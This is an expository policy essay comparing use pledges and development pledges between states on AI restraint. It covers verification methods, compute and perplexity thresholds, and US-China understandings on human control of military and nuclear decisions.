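# Use pledges and development pledges in AI restraint between states

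## How states promise restraint on AI, and how others check

States that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes promise each other restraint, through either use pledges or development pledges. In a use pledge, a state promises not to use AI for a specified purpose or in a specified way, whatever systems it holds. An example is the understanding between the American and Chinese presidents reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In a development pledge, a state promises to limit the AI systems it builds, trains or holds. For example, it might promise not to train any model with more than a set amount of computing power.

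The difference between use pledges and development pledges matters mostly because it affects how easily other states can detect a breach. A state can break a use pledge in a moment, and its rivals usually find out afterwards, if at all. Breaking a development pledge may take months and require chips, buildings and electricity that outsiders can sometimes observe. Arms control has long covered both development and use. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, define it as agreements to control the research, development, production, fielding or employment of weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts access to the underlying technology, New START capped how many nuclear weapons the United States and Russia could deploy, and other rules concern only what armies do in war.

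### Unilateral declarations

States negotiate a treaty, and it binds all its parties. A unilateral declaration is made by one state, or by several acting together, without asking for anything definite in return. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, defines unilateral initiatives as measures to reduce or eliminate arsenals "without necessarily demanding reciprocal action". The study covers nuclear and biological weapons, but the form carries over fairly easily to AI. *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI* (Simon Cleobury, 2023) suggested that the major military powers begin with national declarations that humans will keep responsibility for decisions on the use of force, and only later seek joint statements or a Security Council resolution.

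Unilateral pledges are attractive because they are quick to make. Cleobury points out that governments must agree on a forum, a mandate and rules of procedure before treaty talks on AI can start, and a state acting alone skips these steps. It can also fit the pledge to its own circumstances, which helps when two rivals have very different forces or industries. But Bidgood and Revill identify serious weaknesses. Rivals may not reciprocate, and they have often dismissed such gestures as propaganda. The state can reverse its policy about as easily as it announced it. Unilateral pledges also typically come without any agreed way of checking them.

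A treaty normally specifies in detail what information each party must hand over and what access it must give to its facilities, and the parties negotiate these terms. A state that makes a declaration on its own has no one to negotiate with. It can still invite visitors, but Patton and Podvig (2025) observe in *Verification Without a Treaty* that the rival may decline, and that others can question what the visit proves because the host controls what it shows. They propose demonstrative verification, in which the state publishes its own formal protocol and proves its compliance under it. Few states will be quick to do this when the pledge involves military secrets, since openness that reassures a rival may also reveal weaknesses to it.

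The lack of agreed procedures also makes it harder to tell whether a state is keeping its pledge. Under a treaty, a state that follows the inspection rules is probably following the rest. If it obstructs inspectors, others may presume a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. But a state bound only by its own declaration can refuse inspection without breaking any rule, so a rival can infer very little from the refusal.

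A state's unilateral declaration can have legal force. The International Law Commission (2006), the UN body that works to codify international law, adopted guiding principles for such declarations, drawing on a 1974 judgment of the International Court of Justice about French promises to stop atmospheric nuclear tests. A declaration may bind the state if the state makes it publicly and shows a will to be bound. It can be spoken or written, and it must come from someone with authority, such as a head of state or a foreign minister. It creates obligations only so far as its terms are clear and specific, and if its scope is in doubt, the narrower reading prevails. Other states incur no duties unless they clearly accept them. The declaring state may not revoke a binding promise arbitrarily, though a fundamental change of circumstances counts in favour of allowing it to revoke.

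It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that legal status has little effect on whether arms control succeeds, since states used poison gas in the First World War despite a treaty against it, and some informal arrangements have held. The most useful of the Commission's principles for a rival is probably that terms must be clear, because nobody can tell whether a state has broken a pledge without knowing exactly what it ruled out.

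### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Checking a promise involves separate tasks. Monitoring is collecting evidence about what another state is doing. Verification is judging from that evidence whether the state is keeping its word, and enforcement is whatever others do about that judgement. Many writers count monitoring as part of verification, but even the broad definition that Patton and Podvig adopt treats verification as "fundamentally, judgments" about specified activities. They cite a 2023 report by a group of governmental experts on nuclear disarmament, which expressly included the assessment of unilateral undertakings in verification.

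A Cold War dispute shows why it helps to separate monitoring, verification and compliance resolution. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required the United States and the Soviet Union to put their large early-warning radars on the edge of their territory, facing outward, so that neither could use them to run a nationwide missile defence. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes how the United States detected such a radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, in the early 1980s. The monitoring had worked, and the Soviet Union did not deny building the radar. It argued that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and proposed its own definition of the country's periphery. The United States judged the radar a violation, raised it in the treaty's consultative commission in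 1983 and reported it publicly the following year. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and returned to compliance.

The radar had doubtful military value, and Podvig and Woolf think politics explains much of why the Reagan administration pursued the accusation so vigorously. The accusation was useful to the administration, which was promoting its own missile defence programme. So even though the radar was large, fixed and clearly visible, seeing it was not enough to settle the question of compliance.

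The United States did not need Soviet permission to learn about the radar. Diplomats call a state's own ways of watching another without its consent "national technical means". These are mainly satellites, but they also include signals intelligence, which is the interception of communications and other electronic emissions. The first US-Soviet nuclear agreements relied on these means alone, and data exchanges and on-site inspections came later. Each government judged the other's compliance from what it had collected, and no independent body ruled on it.

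When a state makes a unilateral pledge, its rival must rely on its own monitoring and on whatever the pledging state reveals, which varies greatly between states. In the early 1990s, for instance, Washington and Moscow each promised to take nuclear weapons off their surface ships. American military planning was open enough for outsiders to become certain that Washington had kept its promise, but Patton and Podvig are much less confident that Moscow did.

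For AI the tools of cooperative checking are still immature. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe verification mechanisms as processes or tools that increase one party's confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. Baker and colleagues split the job into confirming that a state's declared large-scale computing is what the state says it is, and confirming that there is none it has failed to declare. They propose six layers of evidence:

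- security features inside AI chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

By one assessment, a determined state could probably get around the chip-based methods until much more research and development is done. The methods that depend on people are available sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that picks loyal staff and watches them.

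Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful, because physical inspection of data centres can often make up for technology that does not yet exist. That is a fair point about treaties, but it applies less to unilateral declarations, which normally do not grant inspectors access. Of the six layers, Baker and colleagues describe only national intelligence as possibly feasible for a state acting alone.

### The life of an AI system

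What intelligence services and other outsiders can find depends on how far along an AI system is. The systems at issue are mostly general-purpose ones, which learn from huge amounts of data and can then do many different tasks. They need compute, the common shorthand for the chips, and the calculations done on them, that training and running AI require. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. People state the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second, and the two are easy to confuse. They are related as follows:

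total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of running time

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that an agreement could set its threshold in either computing speed or total operations (FLOP). The choice affects what a rival must find out. A ceiling on speed limits hardware. Compliance with a ceiling on total FLOP also depends on how long the state ran the hardware and on what, which nobody can work out from the number of chips alone. Ten thousand chips running for a hundred days perform as many operations as fifty thousand identical chips running equally efficiently for twenty.

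Because chips differ, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used chip made by the American company Nvidia. *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, converts chips by comparing the peak number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second with the H100's.

An AI system begins with research. Scientists devise training methods, test them on small models, and collect and clean data. Few people besides their colleagues see this work, except through publications, informants, or a laboratory's hiring patterns.

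Next the developer has to acquire chips, and outsiders can learn a good deal about this step because the supply chain is very narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten list one Taiwanese company, TSMC, that makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms that make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, that makes the most advanced lithography machines. Sales records and company accounts provide further evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. However, a chip's owner may not be its user, since a developer can rent capacity in another country. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore estimates use separately.

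The chips go into a data centre, a warehouse with heavy power supply and cooling. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years and draw as much power as small cities. Anyone who buys satellite images can follow the construction, and in some countries public permits give further detail. Outsiders can also estimate a rival site's capacity from abroad. In November 2026, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest site in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable for facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 H100-equivalents, and doubtful for smaller ones.

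The next stage is training. In pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive phase, the developer runs enormous quantities of text, images or other data through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A shorter post-training phase adapts the result to particular tasks. The operator and its engineers know what the chips are computing. An outsider may notice that the site is drawing power but cannot tell from that what the work is. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, even tamper-detecting meters fitted to the hardware with the owner's agreement can confirm energy use and communication patterns but not the content of the computation.

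Training produces weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection inside the model. The developer stores the finished weights as a file, and anyone who obtains a copy has the model without having trained it. Only people with access to the storage can see the file unless the developer publishes it, after which anyone can see it and the developer can't withdraw it. A state may therefore acquire a capable system without carrying out any of the earlier stages in its own territory.

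Deployment means making a system available for its intended work, with the software and connections needed for that work. Anyone can see a public release, but developers also deploy systems internally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out these internal systems as ones that outside parties neither use nor understand. A military deployment on closed networks would presumably be at least as hard to see.

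The last stage is use. Each time someone gives the trained model a question or task, the chips carry out inference, the calculation that turns the input into an output. This may happen in the same building as the training, and one military application may need only a small part of that building. The operators can see the inputs and outputs, but a rival generally has to work out the use from its effects, if it can recognise any.

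In practice the stages overlap, as when developers retrain systems that are already in service. But they differ enough in who can see them that the wording of a pledge largely determines what evidence will exist. Assessing a promise of restraint therefore requires knowing which stage it limits and what a rival can see when the state goes past that limit.

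## Where the line between using and building falls

One can tell whether a promise is a use pledge or a development pledge by asking which act would break it, when that act is complete, and where evidence of it would be found.

A state's promise that no AI system will launch a missile without a human decision is a use pledge, because the state could own a system capable of doing so for years and still keep its word. It breaks the pledge only when it lets the system launch a missile without that decision. The breach is complete within seconds, and most of the evidence is in command logs and the memories of a few officers. A rival would notice the missile but could not tell from its flight whether a person had approved the launch.

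International law has an older example in the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which bans states from using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the protocol does not prohibit testing such a laser or making one by accident.

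A state that promises not to train any AI model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP has made a development pledge. It breaks the pledge as soon as it continues a training run past that total, even if nobody ever uses the model. Evidence of the breach comes from the chips, their power supply, the records of the run and the staff who worked on it.

A state can sometimes break a development pledge quickly. An H100 chip performs up to 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A thousand of them, running at 40 per cent of that peak, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, and ten thousand would take about three days. Acquiring the chips and building somewhere to run them usually takes months or years, so a state that already has a large data centre for permitted work may finish a forbidden run before anyone outside notices a change. How early a breach begins depends on whether the pledge limits what goes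 into a system, what the system can do, or what it is for.

### Input limits

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement that relies mainly on input limits. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe. The parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. To make large runs hard to hide, the parties would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, together outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues describe their figures as best guesses.

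The limit on clusters supports the ban on large runs well, since sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But they would pass 10²² FLOP in less than three weeks, so a hidden cluster of legal size could carry out mid-sized runs that are supposed to have approval.

To check an input limit, a rival has to answer definite questions: how many chips the state has, where they are, how long they ran and whether they were training a model. It could not answer these from outside for a cluster of 16 chips. The satellite detection that Koopmanschap and Barten consider reliable starts at sites of roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, more than six hundred times as large. Scher and colleagues therefore propose giving inspectors continuing physical access to chips, along with supply-chain tracking, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. A state that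 made the same pledge unilaterally would have to volunteer that access.

The parties would also have to agree on how to count. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent by 16-bit operations, whereas Epoch AI's sales data use 8-bit operations, so the same chip can count for different amounts. For training runs, Scher and colleagues would use the higher of the actual number of operations and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations. This stops a developer from lowering its total by choosing a convenient number format.

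A more serious problem is that inputs are only a rough guide to what a system can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP would match one of 10²⁴ FLOP today, and a state could carry it out without approval. The fall is also uneven, and the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own. Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research for this reason, though research is much harder to monitor than chips.

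Many compute rules also fail to capture changes in how models are trained. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely heavily on other methods, such as generating artificial training data and teaching pre-trained models to reason, and regulators often don't count the compute these use. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Sam McCandlish of the American company Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less. A state could therefore have kept a promise to stay below 10²⁶ FLOP while training some of the best models available.

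### Capability limits

A capability pledge limits what a system can do, however the state built it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, proposed a measure for such limits. He was addressing other developers, but governments could adopt the same measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing models by their perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity:

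log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Researchers also call this score the pretraining loss, since it describes the model after pretraining.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on this measure, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each limit only after reaching a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He did not propose a figure for the first limit.

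In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's own scores and several objections. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the measure an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to solve problems and write code by rewarding good answers.

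Models with nearly the same loss can differ widely in ability. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on a composite score of general ability, and 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports the figures. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A state that pledged in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's loss could have made most of the progress of those years without breaking its pledge.

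Kaplan also thinks a developer could easily worsen its score without making the model any weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing one, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, though it may be extremely capable. That trick would be easy to spot, but there are probably subtler ones. To catch them, auditors would need to read the training code and data and try to draw out abilities that the developer had hidden.

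Scores from different developers are hard to compare even when nobody cheats. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does. The extra tokens lower its perplexity per token, so its models would appear closer to a common limit than they are. Defenders of the proposal replied that this is not hard to adjust for, and Larsen and colleagues agree that a third party could fairly easily build a shared test.

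Limiting only one part of training also changes what developers do with the rest. Kaplan expects them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models behave in ways people did not intend. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could also use the delay to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues worry that such discoveries would build up unused, and that a company that later broke the limit could then catch up very quickly. They still favour the proposal because they think it would slow development and developers could amend it.

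Between rival states, gaming seems the most damaging of these problems. A state would measure its own model on its own computers and announce a number. To check the number, a rival would need access to the model and probably to the training code, which few states would grant. Kaplan suggests also tracking how capable finished models are, how well they evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, but outsiders would still depend on tests run inside the laboratory.

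A state can also break a capability pledge without knowing it. The breach occurs when the model passes the limit, even if nobody tests the model until weeks later. A limit on loss is less likely to be broken this way than a limit on a particular skill, because developers can forecast loss fairly well but find it much harder to predict which skills will appear at which loss.

### Purpose limits

A state might promise not to build a certain kind of AI for a certain purpose, or not to build it until some condition holds. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a similar promise for the company in November 2026, writing that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered human control. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify where the first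 limit should be, who would check that developers followed the rules, or what would happen if one did not.

If a state made the same promise, a rival would have to judge whether a project was likely to produce superintelligence and whether the state could control the result. The state would probably answer both questions in its own favour. A data centre for training superintelligence could look the same as one for training a commercial chatbot.

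Scher and colleagues also begin their draft with a purpose limit, which bars parties from developing or deploying superintelligence, or seeking to. For legal purposes they define it as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, which nobody can safely test for. The draft therefore lets the other parties presume that a party is aiming at superintelligence if it develops AI without authorisation and exceeds the agreement's limits. A rival then has to prove only that the party exceeded the limits, not what it intended.

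Such a presumption makes a purpose limit much easier to check, though only as easy as the input limits behind it. The general promise is still useful because it covers cases that the numerical limits don't. For example, a state that discovered how to build superintelligence with very few chips might comply with every compute limit and still break the promise.

### Acts that fall near the line

A state can use existing AI models to develop new ones. Suppose a state has promised not to train any model above a certain size, and it uses thousands of copies of an existing model to develop better training methods. The copies are only running inference, so the state has not broken its promise. Evidence of this work is in the models' inputs and outputs, as with any other use. To rule out such work, the state would have to make a use pledge, such as a promise not to automate AI research beyond some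 point, even though the danger comes from what it might build afterwards.

The gap matters because automated research could defeat limits on training. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further post-training could turn today's pre-trained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then probably build smarter systems despite a limit on perplexity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft focuses on training. They write that once an AI can substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control inference, using more invasive measures. Their plan for monitoring chips starts by distinguishing inference from training, and that distinction would class automated research as permitted.

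Some AI developers have begun to treat the use of AI in AI development as something to limit in its own right. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed principles for legislation that include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop ever better AI systems (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A rival checking compliance with such a limit would have to know how the laboratory divides its work between people and machines, which is much more than it could learn by counting chips.

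Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular task, counts as building. Scher and colleagues classify it as training because it changes the model's weights. They exclude prompting, in which a user gives the model instructions without changing its weights. The rule is clear, but a skilled user may get much the same result with either method.

A limit on training compute will rarely apply to fine-tuning. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens therefore takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of the threshold above which Scher and colleagues would require approval. Sixteen H100s could do it in about two hours. A state could therefore adapt a permitted model for choosing military targets without exceeding the limit. It would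 break a pledge not to develop AI for targeting as soon as it fine-tuned the model, but would break a pledge not to use AI for targeting only when it used the adapted model. Outsiders would have very little chance to notice the fine-tuning.

A state may also hold a system without fielding it. In 2019 Russia declared a moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles. Such a promise leaves a state free to build and store the missiles, so it resembles a use pledge more than a development pledge. The moratorium has since ended, but Dmitry Stefanovich argues in a contribution to Bidgood and Revill's study that it somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe.

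A state has to deploy missiles with launchers and crews before it can fire them, whereas putting an AI model into service may require little more than connecting it to existing software. Outsiders may not know that the model exists. Anthropic's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that the company had not released, according to 机器之心. The public learned of their scores because Anthropic chose to publish them. A promise not to hold such a model would be a development pledge, since it limits what the state possesses. Yet a state could break that promise in the time it takes to copy a file, for instance by stealing someone else's weights.

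### Test bans

Several states have pledged not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, in which a missile fired from Earth straight at a satellite destroys it. By its wording and timing, this moratorium is a use pledge. It covers one kind of act, and a state can break it in minutes. States may still build and store as many of the missiles as they like, and even test them, as long as the tests destroy nothing.

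A pledge not to destroy satellites in missile tests is unusually easy to check. The collision scatters debris that can stay in orbit for years, and other states can track it with radar and telescopes without anyone's permission. The state that fired the missile cannot clear the fragments away. The pledge also restrains development to some extent, because a military cannot fully rely on an interceptor that has never hit anything. Rivals mainly fear an attack on their satellites in wartime, so a test can alert them before that harm occurs.

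Bans on nuclear tests work in a similar way. In July 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August until 1 January 1986, and for longer if the United States also refrained. The Soviet Union kept its weapons, but other states could monitor for underground explosions with seismometers. Such promises can be checked because the forbidden act leaves a trace. Sarah Erickson, another contributor to Bidgood and Revill's study, suggests that states could also make the anti-satellite promises seem more permanent and transparent through UN resolutions, regular reporting and voluntary exchanges of information.

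Most AI tests leave no comparable trace. A rival might see a trial of autonomous drones on an open range, but it would probably not notice a trial of an AI hacking tool on a closed network. Banning AI tests could also do harm, because developers learn what a model can do by testing it. A state that gave up testing would find it hard to know whether it was keeping a capability pledge.

### The objection from general-purpose AI

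Critics may object that the distinction between using and building fails for general-purpose AI. A state trains a single model that can help with medicine, programming and cyberattacks. Pachocki's account of AI supports this objection, since it holds that developers use various methods to bring out particular abilities but mostly draw on an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data.

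The objection succeeds against development pledges that name a purpose. A state that promises not to develop AI for cyberattacks can still train a general model that is good at programming, and truthfully call the model a programming assistant. The same training gives the state much of what it needs for attacks. Rivals would learn little from watching the training, because the state may never build a weapon in a separate stage.

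It also means that states give up more when they limit development, because a ceiling on training general models restricts useful civilian work along with dangerous work. Scher and colleagues would exempt safe, narrow systems such as self-driving cars, but that exemption would not help a hospital or a software company that wants a better general model.

Despite this objection, training a model still differs from using it. A state does the two at different times, and they leave different evidence, even when the model is the same. If a pledge limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, a breach can be established without knowing what the operators plan to do with the model. Many military uses also need specialized equipment, such as links to sensors, weapons and command networks. A state could promise not to build those links and still use the model for everything else.

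General-purpose AI makes use pledges harder to trust. A state that renounces a weapon can often destroy its stockpile, but a state that promises not to use AI for targeting will probably keep the model, because its ministries and companies use it every day. The state could therefore still break its promise, and a rival could not tell whether it had done so just by confirming that the model exists.

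## How a use pledge is broken and how rivals find out

One can argue that rivals will always learn too late that a state has broken a use pledge:

1. The forbidden use needs no new building, since the state already has the model and the chips to run it.
2. Leaders or commanders can decide on it within minutes.
3. Outsiders see only the effects of the use.
4. So outsiders learn of the breach after it has done its harm.

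The argument is roughly right about hacking and about a single decision to fire a weapon, but weaker for uses that an army has to prepare for. It also leaves out the possibility that the victim can never show that AI played any part, which may matter more than late discovery.

### The Trump-Xi understanding of November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", AsiaOne reports. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, not only systems smarter than humans. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use this term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up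 AI safety channel* (2026).

Later in the interview Bessent described the agreement differently, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A rule about "any military decisions" covers one drone choosing one vehicle to attack, whereas a rule about major operations probably does not, and neither government has said publicly what counts as "major". "Involved" is also vague. It could describe an officer who approves every target or, arguably, one who switches the system on in the morning and leaves.

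Beijing has confirmed much less. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It reported nothing about military decisions, and by early December Chinese officials had apparently not endorsed Bessent's wording. Human control over AI in general might include military decisions, but the phrase commits China to nothing specific. The International Law Commission's principles require a clear, public declaration by the state concerned, and an American minister's account of a private conversation falls well short of that. As Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

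If a warship's automatic defences shot down a rival's patrol aircraft, the rival would know within minutes that it had lost the aircraft, and radar would probably show which ship had fired. But the rival would not know whether an officer had approved the shot. The ship's captain could say that he had, and his own navy would hold the combat system's logs and the voice recordings and have access to the witnesses. Even if the rival proved that nobody had approved the shot, the ship's government could reply that one shot is not a major military action.

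Such a case could easily arise. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2022) noted that shipboard defence systems, unlike the American and Chinese systems for controlling nuclear weapons, did not require a human decision. Neither country trusted the other on the issue. If their navies still operate these systems in the same way, then on the broadest reading of Bessent's words, both countries were breaking the understanding from the day they reached it. They probably never meant it to cover ship defences, but outsiders can only guess.

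### The November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

An earlier understanding between the United States and China was narrower, and both governments published it. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has almost the same sentence, so neither government can easily deny having agreed to it.

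Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters afterwards that the two countries had never made this statement before and called it a basic principle to build on (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). He did not think anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. When a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that the incoming Trump administration would implement the agreement, he said no. A year later, an opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2025) was still suggesting that Trump and Xi ask their governments to work out how to implement and verify it.

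The United States gave up little by agreeing, because it had already declared in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that humans must take part in all critical decisions about using nuclear weapons. Britain and France had made a similar commitment. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) suggests that the earlier commitments made agreement awkward for China, which could appear to be giving in to American coaxing.

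The Western commitment was also broader. *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (Simon Cleobury, RSIS, 2024) quotes the three countries' commitment to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself. An AI system might misread satellite and radar data and produce a false warning that missiles will land in ten minutes. If a president responds by ordering a launch, a human has made the decision, so the 2024 statement has not been broken. Under the Western wording, it would also matter whether people had controlled the process that produced the warning.

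Other states would notice a nuclear launch at once, but learning then whether a human had ordered it would be of little use. A state could also give an AI system authority to launch that the system never uses. Human control would end the day the state delegated that authority, but other states would see no sign of it unless an informant spoke up.

Cleobury regards the 2024 statement as a kind of moratorium, and argues that a moratorium gains value the longer a state keeps it. The argument is persuasive for nuclear tests, because each year without a suspicious tremor is some evidence that a state has complied. It is less persuasive for decisions to launch nuclear weapons, which arise so rarely that a decade without an AI-ordered launch would look the same whether or not a state had automated its forces. The better reason for confidence is probably that leaders have their own strong reasons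 not to hand such decisions to AI.

### Proving that AI made the decision

A victim that suspects a breach has to establish that something happened, who did it, and whether they used AI in a way the pledge forbids. Some events are much easier to discover than others. A missile strike is obvious, but a company may take months to notice that hackers have copied its files, and a government may never learn that another state used AI to sort through intercepted phone calls.

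Attribution, or finding out who did it, is also easier for some acts than others. A missile's trajectory leads back to a launch site, but hackers can work through other people's computers in several countries, and investigators usually have to infer who they are from their tools, targets and habits. In February 2013 investigators published a report attributing years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye, recounts how senior members of Congress supported the finding, while China's foreign ministry called such accusations unfounded. The United States did not indict five of the army's officers until May 2014.

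Governments have become better at working out who carried out an attack, but proving that the attacker used AI is a different problem. Chemical weapons leave residues that a laboratory can identify, and a nuclear explosion leaves radioactive debris, but a shell makes the same crater whether a person or a program chose the target. Brookings' *Steps Toward AI Governance* explains that the American and Chinese militaries are integrating AI models into sensors, data management programs and command systems. Because these models are software, a weapon can look the same from the outside after its owner installs them. Cleobury similarly calls AI "an enabler, not a weapon", and he thinks this is why it fits badly into treaties that ban a category of arms.

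The pledge that Bessent described would be especially hard to enforce, because a rival would have to prove that no human took part at any stage. That requires nearly complete records, while the accused state could answer the charge with just one officer willing to say that he gave the order.

The victim of an attack would have some clues. If hundreds of drones changed targets within a second of each other, people could hardly have been choosing the targets one by one, though a commander might have approved the whole list that morning. A drone that kept selecting targets while its radio was jammed was doing so without human permission. The victim might also recover a drone and examine its chips and software, which could show that it was able to attack on its own, but perhaps not that it did so on that occasion. An intercepted message or a defector's testimony would be better evidence, but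 the victim may well have neither.

A state may even have reasons to exaggerate its AI's role. After a deliberate attack that went badly, a government might blame an AI malfunction, hoping to avoid retaliation. It would be admitting a breach of its pledge to escape a more serious charge, and the victim would find that claim as hard to check as a denial.

### The 2015 pledge against commercial cyber theft

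The United States and China have tried a use pledge in a field where individual breaches are hard to see. At a news conference with Xi Jinping on 25 September 2015, President Barack Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The promise covered only theft meant to give companies a competitive advantage. Both states could keep their hackers and go on using them to spy on each other's governments and armed forces.

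The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity and planned a high-level dialogue twice a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, the dialogue was to review how quickly and how well each side responded. Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* reproduces the White House fact sheet, which includes promises to help investigate cybercrimes and collect electronic evidence. These arrangements helped with particular complaints but did not give either state a right to inspect the other's hacking units.

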